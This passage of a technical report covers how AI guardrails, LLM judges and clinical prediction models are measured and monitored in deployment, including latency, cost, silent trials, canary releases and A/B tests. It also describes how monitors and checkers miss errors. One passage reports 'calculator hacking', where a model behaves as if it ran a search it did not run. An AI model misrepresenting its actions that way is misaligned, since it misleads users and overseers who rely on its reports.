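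The post doesn't say how DoorDash chose the 35 cases, so we can't conclude from them that half of the 6,824 ratings were wrong. The judge wasn't always right either. One restaurant listed vanilla milk but no vanilla coffee, and the judge rated it irrelevant to a search for "vanilla coffee". The people running the audit applied the standard inconsistently to this case, since the post's text says that the judge was correct but its table shows that the reviewers graded the restaurant fully relevant.

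Much of the disagreement came from the vague question raters had to answer. For "healthy cheap tacos", they had to weigh health, price and food type in a single grade. DoorDash replaced the grade with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant sells tacos and whether anything costs less than $12. Miao and Song say differences between the judge and the human raters then dropped significantly, but give no figure. The new questions also exposed gaps in the judge's information. The judge rejected restaurants rated 4.69 because the rule for "top rated" required 4.7, even though the app rounds this to 4.7 for customers.

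In a separate project to label food items, DoorDash found that the consensus of several LLM judges was about 20% more accurate than typical human labels. Hurried human labels are evidently a weak standard, but replacing them with model labels is reasonable only if careful reviewers first decide the correct labels for a sample.

Raw agreement rates can also mislead. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench pairs but scored only 0.51 after correction for chance. Lucky agreement, their explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it, because with three equally likely verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), 85% agreement would give a corrected score of about 0.77. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, and the corrected score probably includes them. If so, the model judges well when one answer is clearly better but poorly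 when people see no difference.

### From the benchmark to live traffic

Errors are far more common in benchmarks than in most live services, and a checker's flags are less likely to be correct when errors are rare. Half of AdaGuard-8B's test examples are policy violations. If only 2% of live outputs violated the policy and AdaGuard-8B's error rates stayed the same, about 34% of its flags would be correct, instead of 96%.

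Benchmarks are also too small and too noisy to measure low rates of false blocks. A checker that wrongly flags none of 500 good examples could still have a false-block rate of 0.6%, which would block almost 600 good answers a day at the support service. If 7% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, nobody can use it to show that a checker blocks only 1% of good answers.

A checker's rank on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its rank on another, let alone on a company's own traffic. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Performance also depends on the kind of error. The similarity scores caught about 96% of the swapped answers without a false block but failed on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

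Live traffic supplies some figures automatically, such as how often a gate blocks or how often a new policy disagrees with the current one. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a gate for AI agents, warns that neither figure estimates missed errors or false blocks. Even if the new policy agrees with the current one 99% of the time, both may be missing the same violations. Only a labelled sample of live outputs, drawn as described earlier, can measure missed errors or false blocks.

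## Measured delay and cost

A checker that does well in tests can still be too slow or too expensive for live answers. The customer waits while the software retrieves pages, writes a draft and checks it. If the draft fails, the software may write and check another:

response time = retrieval + attempts × (generation + checking)

Checks run in series take the sum of their times, while checks run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. Suppose retrieval takes 0.3 seconds, generation takes 4, and three checks take 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. The customer waits 6.5 seconds with the checks in series and 5.8 with them in parallel. Running them in parallel can cost more, because the operator pays for all three checks even when the first would have blocked the draft.

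A check on the question can run while the model writes the answer, so it delays the answer only if it takes longer than the writing. Uber's *Persona Guardrail* instead runs the check first and lets the agent start work only after the question passes. That seems sensible for an agent that can take actions, since a check that finished after an action could not undo it.

If each draft passes with probability s and the software makes up to N attempts, the average number of attempts is (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s. In the running example, 93.3% of drafts pass, so a limit of three attempts gives an average of 1.07. With parallel checks, the average wait rises from 5.8 to 6.2 seconds, but one customer in 15 waits more than 11 seconds. If the same questions fail every time, as in the less favourable case described earlier, 1,470 customers a day wait almost 17 seconds before the software passes them to a person.

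### Why averages mislead

Suppose a 20-millisecond check examines every answer and sends 10% of them to a judge that takes 1.5 seconds. The average delay is 20 + 0.10 × 1,500 = 170 milliseconds, but 90% of answers are delayed by only 20 milliseconds and the other 10% by 1,520. Compared with sending every answer straight to the judge, this cuts the average delay by 89% but makes the slowest 10% of answers take 20 milliseconds longer. In a conversation of five answers, a customer has a 41% chance of waiting for the judge at least once.

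For this reason, engineers also report percentiles. The median here is 20 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile (p95) is 1,520 milliseconds, meaning only 5% of requests take longer than that. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) measured a similar design in computer security. An LLM reviewed 31% of 12,439 cases, which raised the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds and the p95 from 0.2 to 22.8 seconds. The combined accuracy score improved by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

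The judge's speed also varies. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.9 seconds, with a p95 of 3.9 seconds. The p95 for Qwen3.6 was 23.2 seconds, partly because the software retried calls that exceeded the supplier's rate limit. Running several checks in parallel makes such delays more common. If each of four checks is slow 5% of the time, independently of the others, 19% of answers wait for at least one slow check. A time limit caps the wait, but if a check exceeds it, the gate must either let the answer through without that check or block it.

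### Streaming against checking

Streaming shows an answer as the model generates it, so users see text before the whole answer can be checked. An operator can hold back the full text until it has been checked, check and release it in segments, or show it immediately and retract it if a check fails.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two options by replaying answers in a simulation. The average answer had 160 tokens (words or parts of words) in 16 segments, and each call to the checker took 36 milliseconds. The table shows the added delay the paper calculated. The times for the first words follow from the paper's figures for a model that writes 40 tokens a second, and exclude the time before it starts writing.

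| Method | First words appear after | Added delay by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer | 4.04 s | 36 ms |
| Pause the model to check each segment | 0.29 s | 576 ms |
| Check each segment while the model writes the next | 0.29 s | 36 ms |

The third method hides almost all of the checking time if checking a segment takes less time than writing it. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a segment in about 31 milliseconds, slightly less than a check takes, and the added delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds. If a slow judge took 1.5 seconds per check, the last segment would appear after about 24 seconds, compared with 5.5 for a single check at the end. Two segments of 80 tokens would work better, with the first half appearing after 3.5 seconds and the rest after 5.5.

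Checking in segments also gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. Yu and colleagues' checker flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences, but it also flagged 7.4% of harmless ones at some point. At that rate, the support service would interrupt about 7,300 good answers a day. Checkers built for complete answers can do much worse on fragments. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen scored 95.3 out of 100 on one set of complete answers, but flagged 45% of the harmless ones when it checked them piece by piece. Such checkers can also flag problems late because, as *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out, they work better with more of the text. No checker can determine from the first sentence whether a later one will mention the fee.

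Retracting text gives the shortest wait but the weakest protection. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tested a checker that reads the answer token by token and takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. On a set of only harmful answers, the checker's largest version intervened by the end of the harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5%, and never in 4.9%. Even an intervention by the end of the sentence may come after the user has read most of it. A customer who has seen "30 days" may act on it even if the text disappears a second later. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) therefore requires the checker to decide before the software forwards the piece of text that would complete a violation.

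The delay from checking every token also adds up if the model has to wait for each check. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or 2.4 seconds for a 1,024-token answer.

### How fast the checkers are

Most published timings come from the developers of one of the checkers being timed, so they are more useful for learning what affects speed than for choosing a product. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) and *Reflex-Guard* (2026) timed checks on users' prompts. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) timed a small groundedness checker that reads the source documents along with the answer.

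| Source | Checker | Processor | Input | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | Small classifiers | Nvidia H100 | One prompt | Mean 8–15 ms |
| *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* | Model without reasoning | Nvidia H100 | One prompt | Mean 67 ms |
| *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* | Model that reasons in writing first | Nvidia H100 | One prompt | Mean 664 ms |
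| *Reflex-Guard* | Embeddings and a simple classifier | Nvidia T4 | One prompt | Median 41 ms, p99 326 ms |
| *Persona Guardrail* | 30-billion-parameter model | One accelerator | Up to 4,096 tokens | Median 19–25 ms, p99 77–104 ms |
| Liu and colleagues | Groundedness checker | AMD MI300X | 512 tokens | 16 ms |
| Liu and colleagues | Groundedness checker | AMD MI300X | 24,000 tokens | 67 ms |

The times for Liu and colleagues' checker are calculated from the number of inputs it processed per second when handling them one at a time. The 2.1 milliseconds their paper lists for the short input is an average for eight inputs processed together, each of which takes about 16 milliseconds. Batching lowers the cost of a check but doesn't shorten the customer's wait.

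Cutting long documents to save time can make a checker miss many more hallucinations. Liu and colleagues built a test from documents averaging 17,500 tokens and inserted false statements into half of the answers. Their checker found 55% of the hallucinations when it processed the whole document. A checker limited to 8,000 tokens found 6%, because the evidence was often outside the part it processed.

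Model size is a poor guide to speed. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports median times for fifteen models, each handling one request at a time. The medians ranged from 14 to 243 milliseconds, and a model with 15 billion parameters was almost four times as fast as one with 8 billion. The paper's own model took 14.3 milliseconds in that run and 32.8 milliseconds with different software settings.

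Uber's gate is fast because it produces only one token and about 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions that the system processes once and reuses. The measurements exclude network time, and the gate runs twice per exchange, once on the question and once on the answer. It rejects inputs over its length limit, 2.1% of the total, without evaluating them. When Uber was selecting a model, the fastest candidate had a median delay of 81 milliseconds but blocked between a third and half of legitimate requests. Uber chose a model with a median of 95 milliseconds that blocked at most 1%.

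### DoorDash's cascade

DoorDash checks the chat messages that couriers and customers send each other. People write these messages, but checking them raises the same delay problem as checking AI answers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes the three layers the company first used. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast LLM examined the rest, and a slower, more precise LLM scored messages for profanity, threats and sexual content if they still looked suspicious. After several months the company had about 10 million examples, enough to train its own small model to replace the first two layers.

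The new first layer takes under 300 milliseconds for most messages, and flagged messages take up to 3 seconds. Pereira considers the longer delay acceptable because it affects only messages that may be unsafe. Images take about 500 milliseconds. On phone calls, the system can't block words before the other person hears them, so it can only end the call.

How much the cascade saves depends on how many messages reach the LLM. The 2025 post says that the small model handles 99.8% of messages alone. In a talk published in August 2026, also called *SafeChat*, Pereira said that fewer than 10% go to the LLM. Both can be true, but at 4 million messages a day, the first figure means 8,000 LLM calls and the second could mean almost 400,000. The talk also puts the average LLM call at 2 to 10 seconds, so an upper limit of 3 seconds looks optimistic.

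The talk includes a real example of the cascade weakness described earlier. The small model passed abusive abbreviations as safe, so they never reached the LLM. DoorDash learned of such gaps from complaints and retrained the small model, which is now in its ninth version. The company reports that incidents of verbal abuse fell by about half after the launch, but this before-and-after comparison may also reflect the effects of other changes.

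DoorDash prefers to run checks in the background when they don't have to stop anything. The software acknowledges the request immediately and reports the result later, so a slow step or a retry doesn't delay anyone.

### What checking costs

The daily cost of checking has four parts:

cost = N × (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + …) + R × h + F × v + S

N is the number of answers, and each checker examines a share r of them at a price c. R is the number of human reviews, and h is the price of each. F is the number of good answers that customers never receive, and v is what each would have been worth. S is the cost of storing logs. The damage from missed errors is an additional cost, as in the earlier calculation of when to escalate.

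*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) prices a human review as the time it takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. The £2 in the running example would pay for five minutes at £24 an hour. For the judge, *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) assumes 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, which cost about $0.014 at its prices for GPT-4.1, or roughly 1p. If the support service uses such a judge as its gate and staff review everything it blocks, the daily bill looks like this:

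| Item | Number per day | Price each | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | 100,000 | 1p | £1,000 |
| Reviews of wrong answers | 1,800 | £2 | £3,600 |
| Reviews of right answers | 4,900 | £2 | £9,800 |

At 20 kilobytes per answer, a year of logs takes up about 730 gigabytes. Storing that much costs less than £1 a day, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Protecting the personal data in the logs probably costs more. Uber leaves raw text out of its routine metrics, and it samples, redacts and eventually deletes the text it keeps for debugging.

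Human review costs more than computing when the share of answers sent to staff exceeds c/h. With a judge at 1p and a review at £2, that threshold is one answer in 200, and the example sends one in 15. The difference in cost is larger when the work needs an expert. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts a human review of a research proposal at $54.90 and an LLM's comparison of two proposals at $0.0046. The LLM needs many comparisons to rank a set of proposals, but for sets of 30 to 70, human review still costs 346 to 823 times as much.

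A cheap judge can therefore cost more overall. If a better one cut false blocks from 5% to 1%, it would spare staff 3,920 reviews and save £7,840 a day. The operator could pay almost 8p more per answer for that judge and still break even. Even expensive judges cost far less than that. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, 1,000 verdicts cost $12.18 from GPT-6 Astra and $0.044 from JEV, a "decision model" that returns a choice without writing text.

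The cheapest judges are somewhat less accurate. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) found that JEV's agreement beyond chance was 0.38 on contact-centre work, at $0.10 per 1,000 verdicts. GPT-6-Luna reached 0.56 at $0.32, and Gemini-3.8-Flash reached 0.64 at $2.00. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 cost at most $0.29 per 1,000 and was right on 69.9% of the hard JudgeBench questions. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $6.76 and was right on 93.4%.

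A cascade can reduce the cost of judge calls. According to *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), adding a first check saves money if it costs less than (1 − ρ) times the price of the second, where ρ is the share of answers sent to the second check. If JEV had the error rates in the running example, it would send 6.7% of answers to GPT-6 Astra, and the two checks together would cost about $0.86 per 1,000 answers, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

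### Judging every answer or a sample

Judging every answer may be a waste if a monitor only has to estimate the overall error rate. In the running example, using the judge to score all the traffic improved the estimate about as much as 146 extra human labels. Those labels would cost £292 a day at £2 each, whereas 100,000 judge calls at 1p each cost £1,000. The judge would be cheaper than the labels if its price fell below about £3 per 1,000 calls.

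Judges that operators run on their own hardware can cost far less than that. *Our Own Jev* (2026) compared a leading commercial model, at $6.30 per 1,000 sessions, with two self-hosted judges. The smaller judge took 176 milliseconds per session on one Nvidia A100 and cost about $0.06 per 1,000 sessions. The larger took 596 milliseconds on three A100s and cost about $0.62. The self-hosted prices assume $1.25 per GPU-hour and exclude the work of building the judges. Evaluating the team's 148,000 records once would take three days and cost about $930 with the commercial model, compared with about seven hours and $9 with the smaller judge.

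Judging every answer also finds individual mistakes. The running example's judge would flag 1,800 of the day's 2,000 wrong answers, compared with about 90 if it scored a 5% sample. On a route with 4% of the traffic, it would collect 4,000 scores instead of 200. But staff would have to separate the wrong answers from 4,900 false flags, so a cheap judge can create more work than they can handle. In DoorDash's experience, people will carefully label about 1,000 test cases. When the company asked for more, Pereira said, they "would just answer with anything".

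### A judge that works overnight

A very slow judge can still be useful when nobody is waiting for the verdict. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a support assistant at AFIR, the Romanian agency that finances rural investment. AFIR's data may not leave the building, so the agency cannot send answers to a commercial judge. Instead it runs GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, as the judge on the ordinary processor of a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Most of the model stays on disk, and the software loads parts of it as needed.

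A verdict typically takes 10 to 13 minutes. In the main test, the judge compared the assistant's answers with how staff had resolved 130 support tickets and graded 21 test questions. The 151 verdicts took 23.2 hours, or about 9 minutes each. At that rate, the judge can give about 80 verdicts in a 12-hour night, and judging a day's answers from the support service in the running example would take 625 days.

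At that speed, mistakes in the set-up waste a lot of time. A verdict that ran past its length limit was unreadable, and the retry took 30 minutes. Mușetoiu fixed this by having the judge put the scores first and the comments last. Under its first instructions, the judge also penalised the assistant for proposing a fix without carrying it out, although the agency had deliberately given the assistant no power to change anything. This produced a false hallucination rate of 60%, which a human check of 20 verdicts revealed.

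After the correction, people checked the first 21 new verdicts and found about 76% of them sound. The judge's reports of missing database scripts also led to a change in how the software handled long tickets. It had been splitting them into pieces, which often separated a script from the problem it solved. Once the assistant received whole tickets, its answers included 83% of the key database names from the real solution, up from 46%, but the judge's scores for those answers did not improve. AFIR now uses the judge's average scores to decide which applications need work, and it requires a person to confirm any single verdict before anyone edits the documents.

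## Trial runs before a recommendation counts

Before an organisation relies on a new system, it can test the whole chain, from incoming data to recommendation, on live cases while little depends on the result. It can do a silent run, give the new version to a few users in a canary release, or run a randomised comparison, which software companies call an A/B test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with stored data and simulations, then doing a silent run, then a canary release. It recommends full deployment last, after the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to return to the old version.

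### A silent run in a children's hospital

During a silent run, the software logs its recommendations on real cases without showing them to the people who decide, and the team later compares them with what turned out to be right. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that, unlike a test on stored data, this also shows whether the inputs arrive complete and on time, and whether the system would raise more alerts than staff could handle.

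*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidneys when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve on their own and others need surgery. To find out which, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have a test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The model predicted from ultrasound images whether a kidney was obstructed, meaning that the child would eventually have an operation.

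The team measured discrimination, or how well the model separates the two groups, by the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure used earlier to compare small trained checkers. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks obstructed kidneys above unobstructed ones no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The training data covered 294 patients. The team had set aside a fifth of the data, and on that fifth the AUC was 0.90.

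From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients, without showing the clinicians its predictions. The AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The team suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right (42%, up from 36%). The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. The researchers tried several corrections on the same 523 scans:

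| Correction | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Add the child's age and the side of the kidney to the model | 0.51 |
| The same, with all ages set to zero | 0.57 |
| The same, with all sides set to zero | 0.54 |
| Save the images as JPEG files first, with age and side in the model | 0.85 |
| Save the images as JPEG files first, images only | 0.84 |

The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Kwong and colleagues list all three changes as problems they corrected, but nearly all of the recovery came from correcting the file format. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) comment in *AI as an intervention* that comparing the two sets of data beforehand could have saved the team time.

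The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran it silently on 711 further scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, or 0.92 without age and side. This result is better evidence than the 0.85, because the team had found its correction by experimenting on the first set of new scans.

Despite the high AUC, only about one flag in five was correct. At the chosen threshold, the final model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of the others, and only 75 of the 711 scans showed obstructed kidneys. The figures are also less certain than they look, because the analysis treated repeated scans of the same child as independent.

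### How hospitals use silent trials

Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed silent trials of medical AI from around the world. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), they found that hospitals differ hugely in how they run these trials and what they measure. Some trials concentrated on metrics that weren't clinically useful, and others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinic. No formal guidelines exist, but several of the reviewers belong to Project CANAIRI, a collaboration that is developing some, and they want silent trials to become mandatory. A mandate would need to specify which measurements to report. Otherwise, a hospital could comply by reporting an AUC of 0.91 without disclosing that four of every five flags were false.

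Little evidence has been published. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of how clinical AI is evaluated and monitored after development. It included only 18 studies, few of which monitored a system in live use.

A silent run can also help a hospital choose settings. Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode in June and July 2024, as Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. The software detects up to 124 kinds of finding, and each hospital must decide which ones move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. The team applied three candidate lists to 13,802 live X-rays and to 1,282 older ones from patients with confirmed lung cancer:

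| Findings on the list | Past cancers prioritised | Live X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

They chose the middle list. The longest would have prioritised 18 more of the past cancers, but also another 16% of all live X-rays.

Two months was too short to learn which of the live patients had cancer, so the team assumed that 1% did. The estimated share of healthy patients left in the normal queue, 79%, hardly depends on that assumption. A more serious limitation is that the cancer figures come only from patients whose original report had already noted an abnormality, so they don't show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. The paper also estimates that 99.95% of the X-rays left in the normal queue are free of cancer, but with the assumed 1% rate, 99% of X-rays chosen at random would be too.

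### Silent runs of chatbots and agents

Chatbots are harder to test silently because a customer's next message responds to the answer they received, not the new version's hidden answer. Silent testing can therefore evaluate the new version on only one reply at a time.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method at OpenAI that is similar to the silent run. They cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they graded real conversations in the same way. Across several releases, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

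Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the live software, and much less from changes in what users asked. The kidney model had failed for a similar reason.

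Letting an untested version of an agent edit files or send messages on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a third model could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones.

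### Releasing to a few users first

For a canary release, Commey suggests sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours and returning to the old one if quality or user satisfaction falls. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes software that does this automatically.

The main benefit is that failures do less harm. Suppose the support service in the running example releases a version that gets 10% of answers wrong instead of 2%. A two-day canary on 5% of the traffic would produce 800 extra wrong answers, whereas a full release would produce 16,000 in the same period.

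A canary is much less sensitive to small faults. If specialists label 500 answers from each version, they have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to about 5.3%. They would probably miss the rise to 2.8% in the earlier example, which takes about 6,000 labels from each version to detect.

The operator should compare the canary with the old version over the same hours, not with last week's figures. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that the traffic may be changing during the comparison. A rollback also has to restore everything that changed. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends treating the model, its data processing and its search index as one unit. If the new version came with a rebuilt index that contains the old cancellation page, and the operator restored only the model, customers would still be promised 30 days.

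Operators sometimes choose convenient canary users, such as their own staff or people in one region. Any difference in results may then come from the users rather than the new version.

### What random assignment adds

In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns each user to one version of the system, keeps them on it, and compares the groups on outcomes chosen in advance. The groups differ systematically only in the version they get, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance is caused by the version, including how people respond to it.

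A silent run doesn't show how doctors would respond to the system's recommendations. They may ignore a correct recommendation, be unable to act on it, or rely too heavily on a wrong one. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run can measure accuracy, speed and technical failures, but can't establish whether the system would reduce workload or reporting time.

The Greater Manchester run, for example, could show which X-rays the software would move up the queue, but not whether patients would get a diagnosis sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this at five other NHS trusts. The researchers switched AI prioritisation on or off at random by day and analysed 93,326 X-rays. Randomising whole days suits a shared queue, because moving one patient up pushes others back.

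With prioritisation on, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan, the next step for suspected cancer, was 53 days either way. The time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals had too little capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next steps, so saving 13 hours on the report didn't speed up diagnosis. Staff had the AI's findings in both groups, so the trial doesn't show whether those findings help radiologists.

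Studies without random assignment can make a tool look more beneficial than randomised trials do. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* summarises earlier research on software that alerts doctors to sudden kidney injury. Seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes. Three randomised trials suggested less benefit, and one of them found more deaths with the alerts in non-teaching hospitals. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury worsened in fewer patients.

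### When a correct warning looks false

Suppose a system correctly warns that a patient's blood pressure will collapse within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the collapse. In the log, the warning looks the same as a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain how such a model can seem less accurate because staff act on its correct warnings.

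The effect on measured accuracy can be large. Suppose the system issues 100 warnings per 1,000 patients, 60 of those 100 patients would go into shock without extra treatment, and treatment prevents two-thirds of these cases:

| Per 1,000 patients | Silent run | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 100 |
| Shock after a warning | 60 | 20 |
| Shock without a warning | 20 | 20 |
| Warnings that appear correct | 60% | 20% |
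| Shock cases that had a warning | 75% | 50% |

The model hasn't changed and the number of shock cases has halved, but a monitor would report that accuracy has fallen sharply. If the operator then retrains the model on the live data, it will learn that patients like these have only a 20% risk. It may stop warning about them, and the number of shock cases will rise again.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To avoid overtreatment, it starts using a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. The hospital therefore stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy.

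Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When all of them get radiotherapy, 70 with slow tumours and 50 with fast ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, 70 with slow tumours still survive, but only 30 with fast ones do. Twenty more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because tumour growth now predicts survival better. An operator who monitors only accuracy would keep this model and might withdraw the one that prevented shock.

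This problem arises when a system predicts something that people can change. It doesn't affect a factual answer about cancellation terms, since the contract term is 14 days whatever the assistant tells the customer. Scotland's health service has had the problem with its SPARRA score, which predicts each patient's risk of emergency admission to hospital over the next year. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that when researchers developed the new version, family doctors could already see the old version's scores and might act on them.

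### Withholding advice at random

Grading the system only on patients who received standard care, an option that *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers, would probably make its warnings seem worse than they are. Doctors choose whom to treat, and the patients they leave untreated despite a warning are likely to be the ones who looked well. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that a group of patients who received standard care isn't enough, and proposes a hold-out set, a group of people whose scores the system withholds. The outcomes of a randomly chosen hold-out set show what happens without the advice, and the operator can use them to grade or retrain the model.

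In the shock example, estimating the share of correct warnings to within 10 percentage points would mean withholding about 92 warnings from staff. As a result, about 37 patients whose shock could have been prevented by a warning would go into shock.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) set out the objection in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model*. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. But for a model already in use, either the score helps patients, and withholding it harms them, or it doesn't help, and there is no reason to use it. Asking for consent would be fairer, but volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the results. Withholding scores from whole hospitals treats patients in the same place alike, but makes their care depend on where they live.

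But a model that nobody can update properly gets worse for everyone, so Chislett and colleagues weigh each case separately. They think a hold-out set is defensible for SPARRA, because an admission within the next year is rarely an immediate danger and doctors consider much more than the score. They say that using one for a sepsis alert that recalculates hospital patients' risk every 15 minutes would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

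The objection is weakest at launch, when often nobody knows whether the advice helps. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, tested a score for emergency admissions in 32 Welsh medical practices with about 230,000 patients. All the practices eventually received the software, in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. They also had to start reviewing high-risk patients when they got it, so the trial measured the combined effect of the software and the reviews. Emergency admissions rose by about 1% after the software was introduced, and costs rose by £76 per patient per year, with no clear benefit, so the patients who waited longest for the score apparently lost nothing.

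Researchers can also be too sure that withholding advice is harmless. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* describes a 6,030-patient trial of kidney-injury alerts that went ahead without individual consent, partly because the alerts seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare. The deaths in non-teaching hospitals mentioned above suggest that alerts can affect patients' welfare, and that the people who receive them may be the ones at risk.

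### Harms that short tests miss

Even a well-run canary or A/B test can miss a rare failure. If one answer in 100,000 gives a customer somebody else's account details, this will happen about once a day across the full support service. A two-day canary on 5% of the traffic covers 10,000 answers, so it has only a 10% chance of including a case. A 95% chance would require a 60-day canary, and somebody would still have to notice the case. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their simulations, where a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, much as Pinterest does with posts.

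Other harms appear only after the test ends. A customer wrongly promised 30 days won't discover the error until the bill arrives, so a 48-hour canary would record a quick answer and no complaint. In the chest X-ray trial, half the cancer diagnoses came more than six weeks after the X-ray. If the old version is still safe to use, operators can keep a small random group on it for months after the launch.

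Harms that users like are worse, because an A/B test can count them as improvements. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* notes that research on canary releases and online experiments judges new versions by engagement or technical measures. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well in its A/B tests. Similarly, if customers prefer the promise of 30 days, the version that makes it more often may win. Running the test longer or on more users would only make the operator more confident in the wrong version. To catch the problem, specialists need to grade random answers from both versions against the actual terms, without knowing which version produced them.

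## Experiments with people as the final check

In many services, a person has to approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it. How much this helps depends on two figures from the escalation calculation: m, the share of wrong drafts the reviewer misses, and f, the share of correct drafts the reviewer makes wrong. Experiments with professionals give some idea of the size of both.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence that contradicts it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves the promise of 30 days. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, the rejection of good advice.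 Their example is the US warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

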